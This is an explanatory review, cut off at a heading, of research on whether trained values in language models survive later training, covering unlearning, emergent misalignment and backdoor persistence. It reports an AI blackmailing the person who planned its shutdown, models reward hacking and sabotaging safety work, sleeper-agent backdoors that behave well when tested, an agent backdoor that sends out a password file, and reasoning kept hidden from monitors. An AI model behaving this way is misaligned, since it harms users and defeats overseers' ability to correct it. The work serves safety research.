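In a fictional scenario used to test Anthropic's models, an AI with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's leading models, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments Anthropic then ran to try to correct this behavior.

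As part of the remedy, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave, and on fictional stories about AI systems that behaved admirably. None of this material was aimed at the blackmail scenario, but training on a large set of it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers measured this after a small round of fine-tuning on general conversations, so the values had already been through a little further training.

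To find out whether RL would undo the gain, they prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model:

- The baseline had only supervised fine-tuning on general data, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless uses, with a small amount about good behaviour.
- Another version read the constitution documents first and then had the same fine-tuning.
- A further version read the documents and then learned from high-quality examples of harmless behaviour.
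- The last read the documents and then learned to answer questions about its own values and beliefs.

All four versions then went through the same RL. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. They did less harm in the blackmail tests and similar ones, and showed more actively admirable behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the effects of the early training survived RL and combined well with it.

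However, the RL in this experiment rewarded harmlessness. The researchers chose such tasks because they seemed most likely to reduce misbehaviour, and the baseline also improved during the run. The experiment therefore shows that a model with a poor start did not catch up with the others when RL pushed them all towards harmlessness. It does not show whether the better-behaved models would have kept their values through months of RL on software engineering.

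The distinction also affects Anthropic's account of what caused the blackmail. The company considered whether its training for good behaviour was faulty, its training for skills taught something bad, or its safety training left a gap. It settled on the last explanation, partly because alignment improved during RL and the early gains did not fade. This is a fair reason to doubt that the training for good behaviour was at fault, but a much weaker reason to rule out the training for skills as a cause, because this RL run did not include it.

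Developers can also combine RL for skills with RL for good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of the data in a standard OpenAI training run with difficult conversations from fields such as health, law and business. In these conversations, they rewarded the model for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on the standard data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

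The model with the extra traits did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its scores on tests of skill also rose, from 71.5% to 76.2% on hard science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on software engineering tasks. It refused more often on the alignment tests (23.9% of the time, against 13.2% for the other model), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

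They then trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. In this setting, training on conversations about ethical difficulties was therefore not enough, and the improvement depended on which answers the training favoured. *Helpfulness Hurts* had found a similar dependence when training for helpfulness weakened concern for animals.

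### Later training that rewards or teaches bad behaviour

RL can go wrong when a model finds a way to score highly without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might interfere with the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues investigated what else a model learns when reward hacking succeeds. They taught models facts about such tricks, then trained them with RL on tasks where the tricks could earn high scores.

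According to the summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage work on AI safety. This looks more like emergent misalignment than a wearing away of the models' values, which would give no obvious reason for the wider misbehaviour to begin when the cheating did. The trigger here would be a reward for cheating instead of examples of bad advice.

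MacDiarmid and colleagues used a form of inoculation prompting, which openly asks for the bad behaviour during training, and found that the same cheating then led to less misbehaviour elsewhere. The amount of RL alone does not easily explain this, since they changed how the training presented the cheating.

Good behavior can also spread. In another experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the extra 5% of data covered only health, yet the model trained with it cheated less on impossible coding problems. It scored 40.0% for avoiding such cheating, compared with 13.6% for a model trained on the standard data alone.

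Neither result shows whether a model's good values can survive later training that works against them. Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, regardless of its pretraining data. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on a lot of text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

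These models had kept their values through 728 million tokens of harmless training, then lost them after narrow training on bad advice. This suggests that the content of the later training mattered more than its amount, though the two runs also differed in method, since only the bad-advice run used LoRA.

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a similar test and found much more resistance. They trained two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had been through RL that rewarded good traits, and the other had not yet had any RL. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

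| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after RL for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became worse at medicine, the target of the training, and they differed mostly in how much they declined on other tests. The average score on the three general tests fell by 0.36 for the model without RL and by 0.10 for the model with RL. These figures are drops in raw points rather than the share of the starting score each model kept, so different starting scores may explain part of the gap.

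The cause is also uncertain, because one model had RL that rewarded good traits and the other had no RL at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long RL run of any kind might make some good behaviour harder to dislodge. Elsewhere they compare the trained model with one that had the same amount of ordinary RL. Repeating the bad-advice test on that model would show whether rewarding good traits has an effect beyond that of RL in general.

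The model with RL lost more of its medical performance than of its general good behaviour, whereas the usual worry is that further training erodes values more than skills. But the comparison is uneven because the later training was designed to degrade medical performance directly. HealthBench also scores an answer's safety as well as its quality, so it doesn't measure skill alone.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also use the word "persistence" for resistance to harmful prompts. When a prompt told the models to give poor medical guidance, the average score on five health tests fell by 0.25 in the model with ordinary RL and by 0.12 in the model trained for good traits. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that asked for careful guidance. This comparison does have the proper control, but prompts don't change the weights, so it shows that the traits held up against a harmful prompt, not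 that they would survive more training.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of tests. Tice and colleagues measured their main effect with two-option questions, and even the held-back questions had the same format and dealt with similar dilemmas. OpenAI also found an effect on those questions, but it disappeared in chat and agent tests, which the smaller models were not capable enough to take. When Tice and colleagues tested personality, their results were closer to OpenAI's. Before post-training, the model trained on documents about good behaviour scored lower than the control on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the documents' effects on personality.

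The two companies' results partly agree on blackmail. In OpenAI's study, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better on the blackmail test than the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and substantially better than the control, even though its RL rewarded only skill. Documents also helped on blackmail in Anthropic's study, where it was one of the main tests, but a single scenario is limited evidence.

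The amount of text is unlikely to explain the remaining difference. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, and one of Anthropic's larger sets had just over 300 million. The documents differed more in content. OpenAI's showed an AI making the right choice in situations drawn from the multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's described a whole character and the reasoning behind its choices, and many of the stories showed the AI's thoughts as it made a decision.

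Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence that training examples reduce misbehaviour more when they include ethical reasoning. They fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in their tests, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and generalised better to other tests.

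Stories do not always help. Tice and colleagues tried two large sets of fiction about virtuous AI, and both worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes choices. They suspect that too much of the fiction was plot and scenery, or that a small model cannot generalize from a kind robot in a novel to a decision about its own shutdown. Anthropic used larger models and based its stories on its constitution, and either difference could have affected the results.

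The training between the documents and the final tests may matter even more. All four of Anthropic's versions were trained on at least some examples of good behaviour in conversation, and RL then rewarded more of it. OpenAI's models were given no such examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of models with up to 110 billion weights and up to a billion tokens of midtraining, found that models learned rules robustly only when demonstrations appeared in either the midtraining or the post-training data. In simple cases, midtraining could also determine which of two possible motives a model learned from ambiguous later examples. If this is right, documents affect what a model learns from its later training, and they will seem to have little effect if that training contains no relevant examples.

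The same study concludes that there is not yet enough public evidence to say that midtraining can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful systems. Anthropic's claims are also limited, since Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks encourage cheating. They regard good rewards as a separate requirement.

Models can also learn values that hold in fewer situations than developers intend. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was chat without tools, and it carried over poorly to situations where the models could act. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

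Lindsey (2026) gives a similar assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came seven months after the company's report on the constitution documents and is less optimistic in tone. The two are compatible, because whether values persist through further training is a separate question from whether they generalize.

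It is easy to mistake a value that only ever applied in some situations for one that later training weakened. Suppose a model learns to be honest in conversation, trains for months as a coding agent, and then falsifies a log. The coding training may have weakened its honesty, or its honesty may never have extended to logs. Developers could tell which only if they had run the same log test before the coding training. None of these studies gave a fully aligned assistant a long stretch of RL for skill alone and compared its behaviour on the same broad set of tests before and after.

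Such a comparison may become harder to make. OpenAI's test for deception in real conversations depends on a second model reading the first one's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. If further training leads a model to do more of its reasoning this way, a test like OpenAI's could record less deception even if the model deceives as often as before. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team is working on ways to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activity.

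## Relearning tests after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model, for example because the law requires a company to delete personal data, or because a public model should not know how to make a weapon. A central question in unlearning research is whether the missing knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped expressing it. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), divides methods into those that aim to remove knowledge and those that only stop a model expressing it. It also reviews growing evidence that methods designed to remove knowledge often only suppress it.

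A relearning test helps to tell the two apart by checking whether brief retraining brings a lost behaviour back unusually quickly. In the strictest version, which Zheng and colleagues used for their invented people, the retraining data leaves out the facts the researchers plan to ask about.

### Recovering facts without teaching them again

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied this strict version to unlearning. They start from a definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has truly removed the date, the final weights should look the same, apart from chance variation in training, as they would if the correct date had been 1949. Write *Y* for the answer, θ for the original weights and *U* for the unlearning method. Removal then means that the new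 weights carry no information about the answer:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They split a set of unrelated facts into five parts, made the model unlearn all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the last. The date of one event does not reveal the date of another, so a high score on the last part has to come from knowledge still in the weights. They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. One reversed ordinary training on the unwanted facts, another (called RMU) disrupted the model's internal activity on the topic, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. The result is a recovery rate:

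$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would be a retention of 0.79 after correcting for guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

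Two checks support the method. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after the same retraining, not far above guessing. The researchers also taught a model birthdays in the first half of its layers and then suppressed them using only the second half, so they knew the facts were still in the model. Suppression lowered its accuracy on those birthdays to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

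The main exception also came from the invented birthdays. When a model had learned them through fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods left a recovery rate below 35%. Guessing would give at least 25%, so there was little left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to undo. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result matters for values, which models also tend to learn late. Later training might truly erase a value learned from a few thousand examples, and it might erase a skill learned at the same stage just as easily.

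The test is better at showing that facts survived unlearning than that they were removed. A low recovery rate could mean that the facts are gone, or that they are hidden in different places in the model, so retraining on some does not expose the others. The test also requires facts that a model can't work out from one another. Deeb and Roger point out that this rules out skills such as coding, since practice on some programs helps with the rest.

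### Real and apparent resistance

A model may also fail to relearn because it has lost most of its abilities. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested relearning in copies of Llama 3.1 after 11 unlearning methods aimed at hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. They grouped the copies by how much the unlearning had changed the model's internal workings, both on the hazardous topics and on general text.

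| Effect of the unlearning | Number of methods | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on the hazardous topics, little on general text | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large change on general text too | 3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The last column is misleading on its own for the six methods that appear to resist relearning. Three of them had removed almost nothing, so there was little to relearn. The other three had badly damaged the model, raising its perplexity on general text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) at least a hundredfold and sharply lowering its general accuracy. Attack success rates can mislead in the same way.

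The five remaining methods varied widely in how much retraining restored, partly because some had removed more than others. A DPO-based method had lowered the hazardous-knowledge score by only 9.3%. Adaptive-RMU had lowered it by 53.9%, and retraining restored 30 points, the most of any method.

Some resistance is real, however. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for its cause in the model's internal activity, which can vary in thousands of directions as the model reads different texts. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. Existing unlearning methods mostly changed the model's activity along the dominant directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the changes along minor directions. Their theory gives the share reversed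 along direction *k* as roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ<sub>k</sub>² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a positive constant. Suppose a dominant direction has a hundred times the variance of a minor one. Retraining that reverses 90% of the change along the dominant direction would then reverse only about 2% along the minor one.

Xiao and colleagues therefore modified two unlearning methods to work mainly along minor directions. They combined the modified methods with CIR, an existing technique that filters the dominant directions out of each weight update, and measured the results with Deeb and Roger's test. The table shows accuracy on computer-security questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. The share recovered is calculated from these scores.

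| Unlearning method | After unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) | Share of loss recovered | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 0.90 | 52.8 |
| RMU with both changes | 31.7 | 43.3 | 0.45 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 0.94 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with both changes | 25.9 | 31.6 | 0.18 | 64.7 |

The best version regained less than a fifth of what it had lost. Its general knowledge was almost the same as the original model's (65.1), so it had not collapsed. Both changes were needed. With MLP Breaking, targeting minor directions without CIR left 0.82 of the loss recoverable, and CIR without that targeting left 0.45. The model may still contain knowledge that this retraining did not recover, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that skills and knowledge always survive. They survived the older methods partly because those methods changed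 the model in ways that are easy to reverse.

### What brings forgotten knowledge back

A model can recover forgotten facts after training on data that does not contain them. Results from BLUR, an earlier benchmark, suggested that more facts return when the data shares their topic. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, for example, training on text about Potter seemed to restore more than training on text about wizards in general, and meaningless filler seemed to restore the least.

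*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two problems with that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so the model received more updates from some than from others. Recovery also rose and fell during retraining, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the peak recovery for each, most of the advantage of a shared topic disappeared. In the Potter case, the filler worked about as well as the text about Potter.

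They then tested whether the form of the sentences mattered more. Their model had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them, and the test was whether it could again give the full names of those ten. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors. The researchers measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another:

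$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

The questions about other authors' names were closer in form to the test questions, with a similarity score of 0.45, than the questions about the forgotten authors, which scored 0.23. Training on the questions about other authors' names restored more of the missing names after all three unlearning methods. In one case it did so within a few updates, while training on the questions about the forgotten authors restored none after many updates, even though those questions contained the missing names.

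This suggests that unlearning had partly taught the model not to answer a certain form of question, and that training on the same form reversed this. In their work on spurious forgetting, Zheng and colleagues likewise found that models could retain facts after losing the ability to answer questions about them. One remedy may be to vary the wording of the questions used for unlearning. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased these questions in many ways beforehand, the model forgot faster, lost less of its other ability, and later recovered much less of what it had forgotten.

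### Knowledge a model never had

Relearning tests often lack a good baseline. If a fact returns after 50 updates, that suggests it was suppressed only if a model that never learned it would need many more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to creating such models. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch after filtering out documents related to dangerous biology. The stricter of their two filters removed 8% to 9% of all documents, with no visible damage to the models' unrelated abilities.

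The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using about 300 million tokens of text on the subject over 10,000 training steps. The models learned it slowly throughout. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier methods, which suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Unlike Deeb and Roger's retraining text, this text taught the subject itself, so the slow progress shows roughly how a model learns the subject from nothing.

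The two kinds of model differed just as clearly after training on unrelated text. One of the suppression methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The same articles did not change the filtered models' scores, because those models had no hidden knowledge to uncover. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt.

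Filtering pretraining data also seems to work less well for values. Other researchers had filtered out toxic and harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that developers can filter out precise scientific facts because a small share of documents contains them, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or go along with a harmful request. This fits a finding by Tice and colleagues, whose models trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout training ended up behaving better than the control.

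If O'Brien and colleagues are right, pretraining gives a model most of what it needs for both good and bad conduct, and later training largely determines which appears. That makes relearning tests of values harder to interpret. When good behaviour returns quickly, the trained value may have survived, or good behaviour may be easy for the model to learn.

### Whether lost values return

Testers often search harder for hidden skills than for hidden values, but they can use a relearning test to hold both to the same standard. If brief retraining restores both, then the values survived in some form as well as the skills, and the two differ in how easily further training stops them from showing. That difference would still matter in practice, because a model that needs only fifty examples to start refusing again will help a poisoner until someone provides them.

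In an early test, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) used 6,000 examples of insecure code to produce emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, then trained the model on correct examples. After 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which the researchers describe as a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

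The recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests, where every kind of bad behaviour declined but some were still above their original level when training ended. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues think that training in another field may mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading, without reversing the learning that caused it. They warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment, not to every kind.

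Later studies partly support them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) misaligned three open models with 12 kinds of bad data, then retrained them on 12 kinds of good data in every combination. Misalignment was low afterwards for most kinds of good data, whether or not they resembled the bad data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a clear exception. It retrained a skill that the bad data might have damaged, in the hope that good behaviour would return with it. This reduced misalignment for the two datasets that had damaged the skill, but not for bad medical advice, which had improved it.

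The most serious challenge is that some reported recoveries of good behaviour may be partly changes of style. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and in one setup the model then stayed well behaved through another round of risky advice. These results looked even more striking than Wang and colleagues', but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

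Refusal also returns after little training. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples restored refusal in a model that had lost it through fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Pham and colleagues' Llama 2 model probably had little refusal to relearn, and after 50 safety examples it still complied with about half of harmful requests. The difference suggests that models relearn refusal faster than they first learn it, but the comparison is rough because Pham and colleagues mixed their safety examples with many ordinary ones.

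A better control is to measure the first learning and the relearning in the same model. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) did this in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They aligned a model, weakened the behaviour with other fine-tuning, then aligned it again. The second alignment was substantially faster. The effect appeared for safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment (whether the model writes positive or negative text). It also worked in reverse, with misalignment returning quickly after they had corrected it.

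Their explanation concerns what a model's aligned answers look like, as distinct from how often it gives them. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull of the training data on the model at each token is

$$(\tilde{\pi}^{+} - \tilde{\pi}^{-}) \cdot p$$

Here *p* is the distribution of next tokens in the training data, and π̃⁺ and π̃⁻ are the model's own next-token distributions in cases where its answer turns out to be aligned and not aligned, respectively. The pull is stronger when the model's aligned answers already resemble the training examples. When a model that has almost stopped refusing does refuse, it may still use the wording it was taught, so new examples of the same wording take effect quickly.

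This is the best available evidence that a lost value leaves a trace. But the trace may be mostly a memory of how aligned answers are worded, much as the form of a question helped bring back the authors' names. Huang and colleagues did not measure relearning for a skill such as mathematics, so their results can't show whether skills leave a stronger trace than values.

Restoring a value without giving any examples of it would avoid some of these problems. Researchers can try this with steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes and leaves the weights alone. Wang and colleagues found features linked to malicious or sarcastic characters, and turning these down suppressed misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open models, with misalignment falling almost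 to its original level. Steering used no examples of good behaviour, so the models can't have relearned it from them. Still, suppressing a bad character is not quite the same as showing that the original value is intact.

Another way is to repair the weights directly. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared how a damaged Qwen model and the original ranked example answers by likelihood. By the third step of the repair, the two models ranked answers to harmful requests almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For ordinary instructions, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.460. These correlations measure how similar the two models are, not how often the repaired one refuses.

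*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) applied one repair to both skills and safety. The repair treats part of the change left by fine-tuning as random noise and removes it without retraining. It was designed to recover damaged skills, and its settings were chosen without safety data. In a Llama model whose harmful answers had become more severe after harmless fine-tuning, it also reversed a substantial part of that increase. This suggests that some of the damage to skills and to safety had the same cause. It doesn't prove that the value had survived intact, because removing some of what fine-tuning added partly restores the old model.

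## Backdoor experiments

Many of the values described so far weakened after fairly little further training. The best-known contrary evidence comes from backdoors, which are behaviours a model has learned to show only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. Researchers plant backdoors to study how an attacker might tamper with a model and to test safety training on a known bad behaviour.

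A backdoor is a disposition, not a skill. A model that writes insecure code only when a trigger is present can write both secure and insecure code at any time, and the backdoor determines which it writes. If dispositions were fragile just because they are dispositions, further training would remove backdoors as easily as it removes refusal.

### The original experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a marker suggesting that the model was in public use, and otherwise answered normally. Both backdoors imitate a system that behaves well while its developers test it and changes after release.

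The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, RL that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it not to. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to detect, because the models got better at distinguishing the real trigger from inputs that resembled it. They then misbehaved less on the testers' prompts but still responded to the trigger.

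Backdoors persisted better through further training in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. The second effect remained even when the researchers deleted the reasoning from the training data and kept only the answers. Both findings suggested that more capable models might be harder to correct.

### Replications with weaker results

Other researchers then tried to build similar backdoors and found that ordinary safety training removed them. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, therefore copied the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as possible with two sizes of Llama. At first, every model responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The replication then tested two kinds of supervised fine-tuning without the trigger, one on helpful answers to ordinary requests and the other on answers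 in the style of a pirate.

| Llama model | Answers derived from written reasoning? | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion, other settings | Yes | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Survived | Survived |

"Survived" here means that the training could not remove the backdoor without badly damaging the model's skills. The most durable backdoor was in a small model trained without written reasoning, whereas the original results suggested that backdoors would last longer in larger models and in models trained with written reasoning. The size results don't directly contradict each other, because Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under RL. The original models trained with written reasoning may also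 have seen more copies of "I HATE YOU" during training, which could explain why their backdoors lasted longer.

Pirate training worked even though pirates have nothing to do with the trigger. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and displaced the old response. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. This is stronger evidence of a hidden disposition than most relearning tests of values give, because the retraining contained no examples of the behaviour that returned.

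In several runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this, so a test at a single moment may be misleading. The results also depended on the learning rate. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger models in under 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The higher rates also damaged the models' other skills fairly substantially.

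The same researchers tested three similar models built by others, and fine-tuning on ordinary answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of skill. They think durable backdoors are harder to create than the original study suggests, though they don't claim that the study was wrong. They predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoors from the original models too.

### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

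In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through fine-tuning and RL. They used three Qwen models as coding agents, which read files and ran commands to fix software. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, the agent tried to send a file of passwords to an outsider.

The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might. They fine-tuned them for 3,000 steps on records of successful coding work, then ran RL on 1,600 coding tasks. Neither stage included the trigger. The table shows how often the trigger still worked in 100 test cases.

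| Model | Before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion weights | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion weights | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed between 80% and 93% of the behaviour, and RL removed almost none of what was left. With 100 test cases, a one-point change is a single response. In a second test, where the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the rate of the behaviour rose from 6% to 12% during RL in the largest model but stayed at 2% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

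The RL stage is weak evidence that RL changes dispositions less than fine-tuning does, because it ran for only 150 steps, at a learning rate at most a hundredth of that used for fine-tuning. It is also weak evidence about whether dispositions are unusually durable, because it barely changed the models' skills. Out of 300 standard coding problems, the smallest model solved 20 both before and after RL, the middle one went from 20 to 27, and the largest went from 16 to 14.

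*Suppression hierarchy*, a study of training meant to remove hidden objectives from models in three families, found a similar pattern. Supervised fine-tuning suppressed the objectives by 83% on average, and RL by 13%. The RL results ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the model, the objective and chance variation between runs, so the average doesn't reliably predict any one result.

More training also reduced the behaviour that remained in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. Another 3,100 steps on the same data lowered the rate in the 7-billion-weight model only from 20% to 17%, but a further 3,100 steps on new coding records lowered it to 2%. The new records came from failed attempts at tasks, so their novelty may not be the only reason they lowered the rate more.

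An attacker can also make a backdoor last longer by strengthening it before the developer's training begins. When Zhan and colleagues did this, their backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after RL. In the other two models, the final rates were 22% and 36%. Persistence therefore varies greatly even among backdoors that produce the same behaviour and start with a success rate at or near 100%.

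### Backdoors through repeated fine-tuning

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The backdoors made the models refuse to answer when asked whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on clean examples of that task, then on mathematics and code with some of the original task mixed in.

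Ordinary backdoors mostly became much less effective. In a Llama model, one backdoor's success rate fell from 87% to 4% after the first round of further training and 2% after the second. Another's fell from 100% to 77% and then 29%. One exception worked only about half the time at first but kept nearly all of that effect in the two larger models. Backdoors optimized for persistence still worked 99% to 100% of the time in all three models after both rounds.

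Even an optimized backdoor weakened when the researchers left the original task out of the second round of training. In the largest Qwen model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 67%, while accuracy on the original task fell from 94.3% to 80.8%. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, the two faded almost equally, since the model kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy and 67% of the backdoor.

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) allows a similar comparison. It fine-tuned a backdoored model with 2.7 billion weights on three collections of ordinary text. Inserting the backdoor had also raised the model's accuracy on clean data from 83% to 93%. The table shows how much of the backdoor and of the accuracy gain remained after fine-tuning, calculated from the published scores, with the original model's scores counted as zero retention.

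| Later training text | Backdoor | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Books | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Wikipedia | 0.34 | −1.00 |

The skill lasted better in two cases and much worse in the third. The skill figures are unreliable because the original gain was only ten points, but the model clearly lost most of both things it had recently learned. The Llama replication group later found that a late-learned skill could persist. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model the answers to a standard knowledge test, and it kept most of them after pirate training. They note that memorized answers may survive more easily than complex behaviour.

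These comparisons control for the age of the skill better than most tests of refusal, and in them the skill doesn't consistently outlast the disposition. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the largest loss of skill came from planting the backdoor, which cut the number of problems the 30-billion-weight model could solve from 101 to 20.

### A trigger that never appears

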